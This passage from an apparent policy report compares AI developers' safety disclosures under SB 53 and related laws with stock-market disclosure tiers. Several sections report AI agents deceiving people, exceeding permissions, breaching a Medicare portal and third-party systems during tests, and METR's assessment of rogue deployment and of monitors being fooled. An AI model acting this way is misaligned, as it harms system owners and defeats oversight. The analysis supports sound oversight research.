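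The business-focused companies outscored the others by the most on information about what went into the model, with around five times as many points. Much of this information concerns the source and licensing of data, which can cause legal trouble for a customer. The result supports the idea that buyers get companies to disclose risks that buyers bear, but it doesn't show that buyers would also get them to disclose catastrophic risks.

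The three top scorers differ from the frontier developers in other ways. IBM reported a total cost of $10 million for one of its models, and Writer reported $7 million to $8 million for its own. Models this cheap almost certainly used far less than 10^26 operations. AI21 Labs' 2024 report gave a figure of 6 × 10^23, less than 1% of that threshold. All three companies therefore probably belong to the tier with no duties under SB 53. They may be more open partly because they have less to admit, since a small model is less likely to have dangerous abilities. They also have fewer technical secrets that a leading developer would want to copy. The formula predicts more disclosure in both cases, and 13 companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

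Selling to businesses evidently isn't enough to make a company transparent. Amazon sells mainly to businesses but is much larger than the other three, and it scored 39, slightly below Google's 41.

### Safety results at launch

Most of the index has little to do with severe risks. For example, a company can earn points for revealing its water use or its organisational chart. The ranking changes somewhat if we count only the ten indicators that cover the model's risks and the developer's safeguards. IBM still leads with nine out of ten, followed by Anthropic and OpenAI with seven each, AI21 Labs with six, Amazon with five and Writer with four.

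The table compares five frontier developers, using the scores from Wan and colleagues.

| Developer and model | Published risk results at launch? | Named its outside risk evaluators? | Reported how well its safeguards work? | Risk and safeguard indicators met (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | No | No | 3 |
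| Meta, Llama 4 | No | No | No | 1 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No | No | No | 0 |

A "no" in the second column can mean that the developer published nothing, published its results late, or published them in too little detail. The models in the table are from 2025. Newer models from all five developers should at least have the summary of risk assessments that SB 53 now requires.

Of the 13 companies, 12 published results on what their models can do, but only four published results on risks at launch. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since good capability results help sell a model, while an admission of risk could help someone sue the developer.

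The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) similarly found a substantial gap between the top three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and a second group made up of xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers. The second group had major gaps in what they disclosed about risk assessment, though some had begun to improve. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so its grades reflect strong views about what companies should do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) makes the same point about the institute's review panel. Google also ranks higher in the index than in the table, which suggests that its position depends on what the judges count.

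Published results are much rarer among Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites a Reuters report, SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them. Nine models (1.1%) had a published result by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the 857 models (95%).

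The count gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model. Many of the 857 were presumably small models that few people would expect a company to test for catastrophic risks. The companies may also have run tests that they didn't publish. A fair comparison with American developers would need a count of all their releases too. Even so, nine models in nearly six years is very few for companies whose best models are only months behind the frontier.

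The Chinese companies fit the prediction that silent companies will mostly stay silent, but they are a weak test of it because nobody was penalizing them for silence. Many of them also let anyone download their model weights for free, so cautious customers have no price to push down. This can't fully explain their silence, though, because IBM and AI21 Labs also release their weights and publish far more.

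### Safety frameworks that change without notice

Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own safety framework, so outsiders need to know when the framework changes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected almost every public version of the frameworks of twelve developers. Seven had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu also checked whether a reader would have learned of each material change from the developer's account of the revision alone, such as a changelog or blog post.

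Eight of the revisions, containing 392 material changes, came with an account from the developer. By the strict measure, 64% of these changes were "silent", meaning that the developer did not say in the account which commitment had changed and in what direction. This includes changes the developer only hinted at, for example by saying that some procedural commitments had changed without saying how. If a hint counts as disclosure, the silent share falls to 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

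About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and counting these, just under half of all changes were weakenings. Developers were silent about 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The threshold originally referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress compared with the rates of 2020–2024. The revised version dropped the "2x" and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". The revision makes it harder to argue that a model which doubled the pace of research has crossed the threshold.

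Anthropic has the best record of showing its changes, though it chooses when to do so. It published a *redline*, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. That revision contained 86 material changes, 58 of them silent by the strict measure. One of the silent changes removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might call for stronger safeguards.

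It is fairly safe to conclude that readers miss a lot if they rely on developers' summaries, but the exact percentages, including the 64% figure, are uncertain. Zhu used Claude models to help classify the changes and check the results, and no second person classified them independently. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. When two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 commitments, the strict rates for that sample were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's classification. Most of the differences were about whether an announcement was clear enough to count.

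SB 53 has not visibly helped so far. The silent share was 60% in the three revisions completed before the act took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse, but it may make no difference, because a developer can give the required justification in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. This would take little work, since they know what they changed and software can mark the edits. In one small revision that Zhu checked closely, Anthropic's redline marked all five material changes, while its written summaries left out two.

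### What companies filed under the training-data law

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It is not a safety law, but it took effect at about the same time as SB 53 and shows how companies respond when a law requires disclosure but lets them choose the level of detail.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how lawmakers weakened the requirement. An early version of the bill called for "a description" of the data. After opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and vague definitions, lawmakers changed this to "a high-level summary" and allowed companies to give the amount of data as a general range. The act has no enforcement provisions of its own.

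OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted documents soon after the law took effect. OpenAI's is short and lists broad categories, such as publicly available data, data from partners and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI, from Search to YouTube, and acknowledged that the data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic posted the most detailed document and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three is specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright.

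xAI sued in federal court to block the law. It argued that the state was taking its trade secrets and forcing it to speak, in breach of the Fifth and First Amendments. Part of its case was that the law does not explain how the information would help consumers, so the main beneficiaries would be xAI's competitors.

AI developers have responded much as companies did to the 1964 amendments, when most complied with a legal duty to publish. But those companies had to publish audited accounts, whereas an AI developer could comply with AB 2013 by publishing a few vague paragraphs. Two of these three documents appear to give only the minimum detail needed to comply. SB 53 should produce more informative documents because it is more specific and carries a fine, though it also lets the developer decide how much detail a summary needs.

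### Reporting incidents

Unlike safety evaluations, which are mostly about what might go wrong, incident reports describe failures that have already happened. OpenAI has recently published many of these reports. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the total at 19 cases of misbehaving AI agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a more serious case. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government, which was responsible for the portal, did not learn of the breach until September. The people whose records were at risk need not have been OpenAI customers.

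SB 53 probably would not have changed this. A breach of a health database may well not count as a critical safety incident. Even if it did, the act would have required OpenAI to tell California's emergency office but would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

The number of published incidents is also a poor guide to safety. A developer that reports 19 cases looks worse than one that reports none, although the second may have searched less carefully or not published what it found. Readers who assume that no reports means no incidents reward developers for hiding them. The stock market has the same problem, but auditors at least check the accounts of companies in its upper tiers. AI developers have no equivalent check that their incident lists are complete.

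Some of this information may be moving out of public view. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, reviewed how 13 organisations report on the effects of their models. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure, and that progress on public reporting is uneven. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) lists incident reporting as one of the four practices the review examined.

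### Whether the documents can be compared

An investor can compare the revenue of two companies on OTCQX because both must follow accounting standards that define revenue. AI developers have no agreed definition of risks such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Readers may therefore be unable to tell from two system cards which model is safer, even if both cards are accurate.

Suppose two developers each report that their model correctly answered 40% of the questions on a virology test. The first tested the finished product with all its safeguards on. The second tested an earlier version trained to comply with every request. The first figure shows how much help an ordinary user could get, while the second is closer to a measure of the model's underlying ability. The second developer's finished product might answer almost none of the questions. Unless both system cards describe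 the version tested, a reader could easily conclude that the models are equally dangerous.

Outsiders could resolve some of these differences by repeating the tests, but only IBM, of the 13 companies in the transparency index, published the code and prompts for its risk evaluations. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much of its capability test material was also in its training data, even though a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is.

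Developers also set their own thresholds for what counts as dangerous, and seven of the 13 companies published them. One company may rate a risk "high" that another would rate "moderate". Readers can't always compare a company with its own past either, as Google DeepMind's missing "2x" shows. Developers may also drop tests from one model to the next. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic's latest round of risk assessment did not include a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help.

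Outside testing helps less than an audit does, because a company can't rewrite the auditor's opinion attached to its accounts. OpenAI, by contrast, has the final say over what its system cards include from outside evaluators' reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Some evaluators can publish separately, but they may need the company's approval if they tested a model before its release.

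A single fixed set of tests could become too easy within a year as models improve, and developers might train their models to do well on it. Developers could instead standardise how they describe their tests. In each system card, they could state which version of the model they tested, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had, and what result would have led them to delay the release. Readers could then see much more easily when two results measure different things, and developers would still be free to write better tests.

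Until something like this exists, a tier for "developers that publish safety evaluations" would be much less informative than OTCQX, because it would include both developers that ran a thorough set of tests and developers that ran a few easy ones.

### Legal tier, customers or company culture

Legal tiers can't explain the differences in the transparency index, since the researchers scored the companies before the state laws took effect. The laws have probably raised the minimum level of disclosure since then. But companies with the same duty under AB 2013 responded very differently, and companies covered by SB 53 still change their safety frameworks without clear notice. Legal tiers seem to have more effect on whether a large company publishes a document than on how useful the document is.

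The type of customer explains more. On the ten indicators for risks and safeguards, companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged six points, and those that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged just under three. But scores in the second group varied widely, even among companies that train frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored seven, Google scored three, and xAI scored zero.

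Wan and colleagues conclude that such differences mainly reflect how much priority a company gives to transparency. This seems right for the frontier developers, though "company culture" may be little more than a label for whatever the other two explanations leave out, which could include a founder's views, pressure from staff, or how many lawsuits the company is fighting. Culture is also hard to base policy on, because a regulator can change a company's duties much more easily than its culture.

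The stock-market evidence also suggested that companies that already disclose would be more willing to support mandatory disclosure. Anthropic, which has the highest overall score among the frontier developers in the index, supported SB 53, while xAI, which tied for the lowest, challenged the training-data law in court. Both cases fit the prediction, but two companies are weak evidence, and each may have had other reasons.

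The evidence is weaker for the prediction that few developers would climb. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven scored lower in 2025, but an unknown part of that decline comes from the change in the indicators. From 2023 to 2025, AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66 and Amazon from 12 to 39. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but were the bottom two by 2025.

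## Leaving the tiers: companies that go dark and models kept in-house

A company can leave a disclosure system by going dark, ending its public reports while outsiders still own its shares. AI developers have no exact equivalent, but they can keep a model in-house. The public learns most of what it knows about a model only when the developer releases it.

### How a company goes dark

*Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) describes how a company stops reporting to the SEC. It may do so if it has fewer than 300 *holders of record*, or fewer than 500 if its assets have stayed at or below $10 million for three years. The company files Form 15, a single page that gives the number of holders and the rule it is relying on, and the SEC has up to 90 days to refuse. A company listed on an exchange must also delist, which on the New York Stock Exchange required the board's approval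 but no shareholder vote.

A holder of record is whoever appears on the company's list of shareholders. Most investors hold their shares through a broker or bank (in *street name*), and the SEC counts each of those institutions as one holder. A company with 200 investors who hold their shares directly and 3,800 who hold them through a total of 60 brokers therefore has 260 holders of record, and can go dark. A group of institutional shareholders asked the SEC in 2003 to count the real owners, and an SEC advisory committee recommended the same in 2006, but the thresholds are still based on holders of record.

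A company just over the limit can reduce its number of shareholders. In a reverse split of one share for every 1,000, anyone with fewer than 1,000 shares ends up with a fraction of a share, which the company buys for cash. The company can also offer to buy back shares from anyone who wants to sell. Both methods require a filing called Schedule 13E-3, which includes an independent opinion on whether the deal is fair.

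The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 made it easier for companies to stay out of the SEC's reporting system, but made it easier to leave only for banks. It raised the threshold for registering from 500 holders of record to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited investors. The threshold for leaving rose to fewer than 1,200 holders for banks but stayed at fewer than 300 for other companies. An industrial company with 1,000 holders of record, nearly all accredited, therefore doesn't have to start reporting, but can't stop if it already does.

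### Why companies leave

Leuz and colleagues found 484 companies that went dark between 1998 and 2004 and compared them with 2,061 that had few enough holders to do the same but kept reporting. Departures rose from 65 in 2002 to 183 in 2003, after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 imposed expensive checks on companies' internal controls and closer scrutiny of executives. The researchers associate the act with about ten extra departures a month.

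The companies' share prices fell by about 10% over the 11 trading days around the news, after adjusting for the returns of companies of similar size. The fall is odd if managers were right that leaving would save money. A company acting for its shareholders would leave only if the savings outweighed the loss of liquidity, so the news should have raised its share price. Leuz and colleagues offer two explanations and find support for both.

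One explanation for the fall in share prices is that going dark saves money but also reveals bad news. Investors may infer that the company is too weak to afford the reports, or that it doesn't expect to need new capital because it has nothing to invest in. The companies that left were smaller, more indebted and closer to bankruptcy than those that stayed. A company at the 75th percentile on a standard measure of financial distress was 60% more likely to go dark than one at the 25th. Prices also fell further at companies that spent heavily on research, whose prospects are harder for outsiders to judge.

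The other explanation is that insiders take a company dark to protect what they get from it, such as generous pay, cheap loans or contracts with their other businesses. Companies with few independent directors and no institutional investors were more likely to go dark. Companies with plenty of cash and little to spend it on were also more likely to do so, and moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on this measure raised the chance by 36%. Share prices fell less where outsiders kept some protection, such as at banks, which still report to their own regulators, and at companies that had to file Schedule 13E-3. Marosi and Massoud (2007), a separate study also called *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, similarly found more insider ownership and less institutional ownership at companies that left.

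Companies that aren't in distress also go dark. Niagara Corp., a steel company with annual sales of nearly $300 million, reported healthy growth in sales and earnings and minutes later announced that it was going dark, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

A company that only wanted to avoid lawyers' and auditors' fees could still have posted simple accounts on a website, but just 44 of the 484 companies did. When the researchers telephoned, another 17 were willing to share financial information privately, though many of the numbers no longer worked. Some companies may have worried about helping competitors, but cost alone doesn't seem to explain why so few posted accounts. The study can't establish how many departures were self-serving, and insiders at a struggling company could easily have wanted both to save on fees and to serve their own interests.

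Liquidity fell after companies left, even at those that had already been trading on the Pink Sheets and so did not change venue. Banks and companies that kept posting accounts did not see the same fall. Pink Sheets quotes did not depend on disclosure in those years, so this is further evidence that investors value the information as well as the quote. (The companies that kept posting may also have been healthier.)

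Going dark probably has greater drawbacks today, since a company that publishes nothing now loses its public quote too. But a company can stop reporting to the SEC and file less demanding reports with OTC Markets Group instead. Bartlett and Honigsberg's concern about the Expert Market applies here too, since insiders make the choice for all the other shareholders.

### Models that stay inside the company

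SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. The act's text, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't count it as release when outsiders get access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore finish a model, have outside experts test it and use it to help build the next model without publishing a transparency report.

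A developer that keeps a model in-house stays in its tier, unlike a company that goes dark. A large frontier developer must explain in its published safety framework how it reviews risks and safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. That includes the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links this provision to growing concern about AI systems evading the controls on them.

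The public framework describes the developer's procedures, but the results of those procedures go only into the confidential quarterly summaries for California's Office of Emergency Services. Lawmakers amended the bill to remove risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosure requirements, according to a California Legislature analysis. The office's yearly public report must cover safety incidents but need not cover these summaries. The act doesn't specify what a summary must contain beyond "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use.

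New York's rules are similar but give the state more control. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail" and lets the new state office share the summaries with other government bodies. SB 53 expressly allows such sharing for incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention the summaries. New York's annual report may also include anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, so the public could learn something about internal use from it.

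The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that the RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower protections. This gap matters more when a model is unreleased, because customers and independent researchers can't examine it and employees may be the only people who know about a problem.

Both states' rules on internal use apply only above the revenue threshold. If a start-up raised $3 billion and trained a model above the computation threshold but sold nothing, it would have no revenue and so would not need a framework or have to send quarterly summaries. It also would not need a transparency report if it had not released the model. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but otherwise it could work on one of the world's most capable models without describing it to anyone.

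The EU's rules can apply long before a model's release, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will meet the computation threshold for systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must also tell the AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But this information goes in a report tied to the model's launch on the EU market, so the office may learn about months of internal use only after it has happened. It is less clear what a developer must disclose about a model it never intends to sell in Europe.

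### What developers could disclose

None of these laws specifies in detail what a report on internal use should contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest 15 questions for developers to answer, grouped in four categories. The questions also cover models on sale if the company uses them for sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining its core systems. A model that quietly inserts a flaw into its successor's training code is dangerous whether or not the public can use it.

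| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Why a developer might object |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research skills; share of internal computation they use | Competitors learn its strategy and may speed up in response |
| Use | Tasks; how long models work without human direction | Reveals working methods; weak oversight looks bad |
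| Safeguards | Monitoring; attempts to defeat that monitoring; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | May show attackers, or the model itself, where the weak points are |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Exposes poor procedures |

If developers won't answer all 15, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: which worrying behaviours the company looks for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it has, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. The last is probably the most useful, because outsiders can follow a number over time. A fall in that share from 80% to 20% in a year would show that people were losing track of the work, even if every written policy stayed the same. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the figure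 may be better suited to private reports to regulators.

They want developers to report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly, with a summary for the public and the details for regulators or trusted evaluators. They prefer this to a section in each system card, which would miss internal work unconnected to a release.

They admit that verification is the main difficulty. A developer could understate the risks, and nobody outside could check without access to the model and the systems around it. They still argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework, which gives regulators a written record to use if a claim later turns out to be false.

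This argument seems too optimistic. A written record deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the truth. If a developer sees a 10% chance of discovery, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. Damage to its reputation would cost more, and employees who know the truth make an outright lie risky. But a developer rarely needs to lie, because it can say that "human experts review important changes" without saying how many changes it considers important. Charnock and colleagues also cite a concern that pressure to disclose could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely.

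Charnock and colleagues don't estimate the staff time or money their reports would take, though they expect most of the burden to come at the start. They also don't settle which answers should be public, and they warn that developers might treat the list as a maximum.

### METR's assessment of four companies

Outside access is the obvious remedy for reports that nobody can check. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the resulting assessment of whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

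METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

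A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. METR does not think the models of that time could easily have done the same. The most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, and monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

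METR's assessment was more credible on these points than any company's own report could have been, and it covered whole companies instead of one model at launch. It still has serious limits. The companies took part voluntarily and could decline next time, and xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part. METR also relied partly on the companies' own statements, such as that they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look readable. The reassuring half of the conclusion depended on weaknesses in the models of February and March 2026, and METR expected those weaknesses to fade.

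METR says its assessment shows that periodic reviews of this kind are practical. But a company on OTCQX that refused its yearly audit would lose its tier, and none of the four developers would lose anything comparable by refusing METR's next review.

### What a developer gives up by withholding a model

When a company goes dark, its shares usually become harder to sell and their price falls. A developer that keeps a model in-house gives up sales but may get faster research. Suppose it could earn $500 million over the next three months by selling a new model. If it instead uses the model for its own research, along with the chips that would have served customers, its next model will be ready a month earlier, which it values at $600 million. It would then keep the model in-house even if writing a system card cost nothing.

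The size of the gain is uncertain. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, a model it used widely in-house before release, made its staff four times as productive on average. Research probably sped up by less, since it also depends on chips and on how long experiments take. But the gain should grow as models take over more of the work, whereas outside shareholders get no such gain to offset the penalty when a company goes dark.

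Nondisclosure is also harder to notice when a model is kept in-house. When a company goes dark, its Form 15 is public, and anyone can see that its reports have stopped. Outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists, so they have no reason to be suspicious when its developer doesn't describe it. The model also has no customers who could demand a lower price for the lack of disclosure.

A model kept in-house can still harm people outside the company, for example if thieves steal the weights or the model escapes the company's control. In this respect, keeping a model in-house is closer to going dark than to going private. Outside shareholders of a company that goes dark still bear the risk but have less information. When a company goes private, a buyer generally pays the outside shareholders for their shares, and Leuz and colleagues found that share prices rose on the news.

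A developer's most capable model can therefore be the one it describes least in public. This isn't inevitable. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos before releasing it, including a large jump in its hacking abilities. Developers also need revenue, so they presumably sell most withheld models or replace them with better ones within months, whereas a company can stay dark for decades. A few months is still a long time, though, because a withheld model may be helping to build its successor.

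Withholding a model may also be the safest choice, particularly if tests show that it could help people carry out attacks. Disclosure rules should not push developers into releasing such a model or punish them for withholding it. Rules can avoid this by requiring reports on a fixed schedule, as OTCQB's do. If a developer had to publish a short account of its strongest model every quarter, released or not, it would gain no secrecy by keeping the model in-house and face no extra paperwork for releasing it.

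## Whether investors, customers and insurers price model risk

Regular reports would tell outsiders more about a developer's strongest models, but readers can penalize a developer for bad news only if it needs something from them. Over-the-counter issuers need investors to buy their shares, and investors offer less for shares in a company that publishes nothing. AI developers need investors, customers and insurers. The priced share (λ) depends on whether any of these groups pays less, or charges more, when a model is dangerous or badly documented.

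### What Anthropic told investors

The best evidence on investors comes from Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a Form S-1, the registration statement a company submits to the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. Every S-1 has a section on *risk factors*, which lists what could make the shares lose value. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 and 15,600 in the one Meta filed when it went public.

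The length is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because lawyers have good reason to include every danger. Investors who lose money have a harder time suing over a danger that the company described in advance. But Anthropic's warnings are unusually specific. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

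Anthropic also warned investors that its models have become better at hiding their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The models do a growing share of the company's coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could introduce flaws into its successors. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards against misuse are "incomplete" and that people have already got around them.

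The table separates how some of these risks could harm shareholders from how they could harm everyone else. The warnings are Anthropic's, but the last column is mostly inference.

| Risk in the filing | Cost to shareholders | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Models break into real systems during tests | Claims, regulation, lost trust | Owners of the systems, and people whose data they hold, are harmed |
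| Models help someone build a weapon | The same | Victims of an attack could number in the thousands or more |
| Misaligned models corrupt the company's own research | Worse products, more incidents | Potentially very large harm |
| A catastrophe exceeds what insurers can cover | Uninsured claims | Victims may go unpaid |
| Anthropic delays or withholds a model after worrying tests | Lost sales and customers | They are probably safer |
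| Anthropic refuses some military uses of its models | Lost government business | People at risk from those uses are probably safer |

In the last two rows, the risk to shareholders comes from the developer's caution. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that holding back a model could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. An investor who cares only about returns might therefore pay less for shares in a developer that takes its own test results seriously.

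Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing counts harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti's register of 103 AI risks includes harms to people who had no say, such as a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions *deskilling*, the loss of human skills through relying on AI. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else.

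This criticism is fair, though it applies to every prospectus. More worryingly, writing for investors may change how a company describes the largest risks. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what it would give up for safety. Anthropic did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is more than any other large company has told its investors. But it presented these risks as concerns that others, including its own staff, had raised.

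### Whether the share price reflects safety

Investors bid up Anthropic's shares even though they had read for more than three weeks that the company's technology might end humanity. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November as a $1.5 trillion company (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The shares closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

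Investors already knew about the risk, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. The offer price may therefore have included a discount for it, but nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without one.

The later price movements are also weak evidence on whether investors price model risk. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) linked a fall on the second day to weak enthusiasm for AI shares in general. On 24 November the shares fell below their IPO price of $83. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) suggested a rival backed by Nvidia and a prominent analyst's warning as reasons. By 4 December the shares had recovered to $91.88, after rising 11% in a day, according to EconoTimes.

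Analysts seem to focus mainly on risks other than model risk. Before the S-1 came out, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, published a scorecard for Anthropic that singled out the company's dependence on a few suppliers of computing power as "the priced risk". PitchBook also rated Anthropic's governance, but largely on questions such as who would control the votes.

Economists usually measure what investors think of bad news with an *event study*, which compares a share's movement around the news with the market's. There don't seem to be any good event studies of AI safety incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no exchange-traded shares before 2026, and safety incidents are a small matter for diversified companies such as Alphabet, Google's owner. Investors do react to AI news that could affect profits. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in one day in February 2023,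 after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement.

Even with Anthropic's shares trading, the effect of a typical incident would be hard to detect. Suppose an incident adds $5 billion to the costs that investors expect, which is a third of 1% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. If the shares usually move by about 5% a day for unrelated reasons, a researcher would need around 900 such incidents to clearly distinguish the average fall from those movements. The over-the-counter studies could draw on hundreds of companies that changed their disclosure at about the same time, but there are only a few frontier developers.

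More listings would help a little. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in May, covers xAI, which SpaceX owns. Its risk factors take up 38 pages, compared with about 94 in Anthropic's, even though SpaceX also has rocket and satellite businesses. SpaceX went public in June and raised $75 billion, but its share price is weak evidence of how investors view xAI's safety because they are buying the whole business. OpenAI would be a better comparison for Anthropic. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had submitted an S-1 confidentially but had not decided when to list.

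Shareholders who worry about safety can sell, but they have little power to change the company. SpaceX told investors that Elon Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company more or less indefinitely through a special class of shares. Insiders at many over-the-counter companies have similar control.

### Why the law asks what matters to an investor

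Securities law mostly requires companies to disclose what is *material*. The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its size, in light of the company's activity as a whole.

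The test follows from the law's purpose of helping people decide what to do with their money. It also keeps documents readable. The court in *TSC* worried that a lower standard would bury shareholders in trivial information.

But a risk of enormous harm to outsiders can still be immaterial to a company's investors. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage to strangers, and the developer would have to pay a tenth of it. The public's expected loss is $500 million a year, while the developer's is $50 million, or about 0.003% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. A start-up worth $1 billion with the same model would have a 1% chance of losing everything, which is an expected loss of 1% of its value, and it would probably have to tell its investors. The larger a company is, the larger the risks it can leave undisclosed under the materiality test. Even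 $1 billion of property damage, the point at which SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic, is less than 0.07% of what Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading.

The State of AI, a website, predicted that Anthropic would "translate" catastrophic risk into regulatory, reputational and liability risks, since disclosure rules are based on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial. The prediction was about half right, because Anthropic named the catastrophic risk directly and then explained why it mattered to the business.

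Strauss, O'Reilly, Rosenblat and Moure (2025) built a dataset of AI-related filings on Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events between their regular reports, usually within four business days. The 1,741 companies in the dataset rarely reported risks in these filings. This isn't very surprising, because companies have some freedom over which AI news to announce and would rather announce a new product than a near miss.

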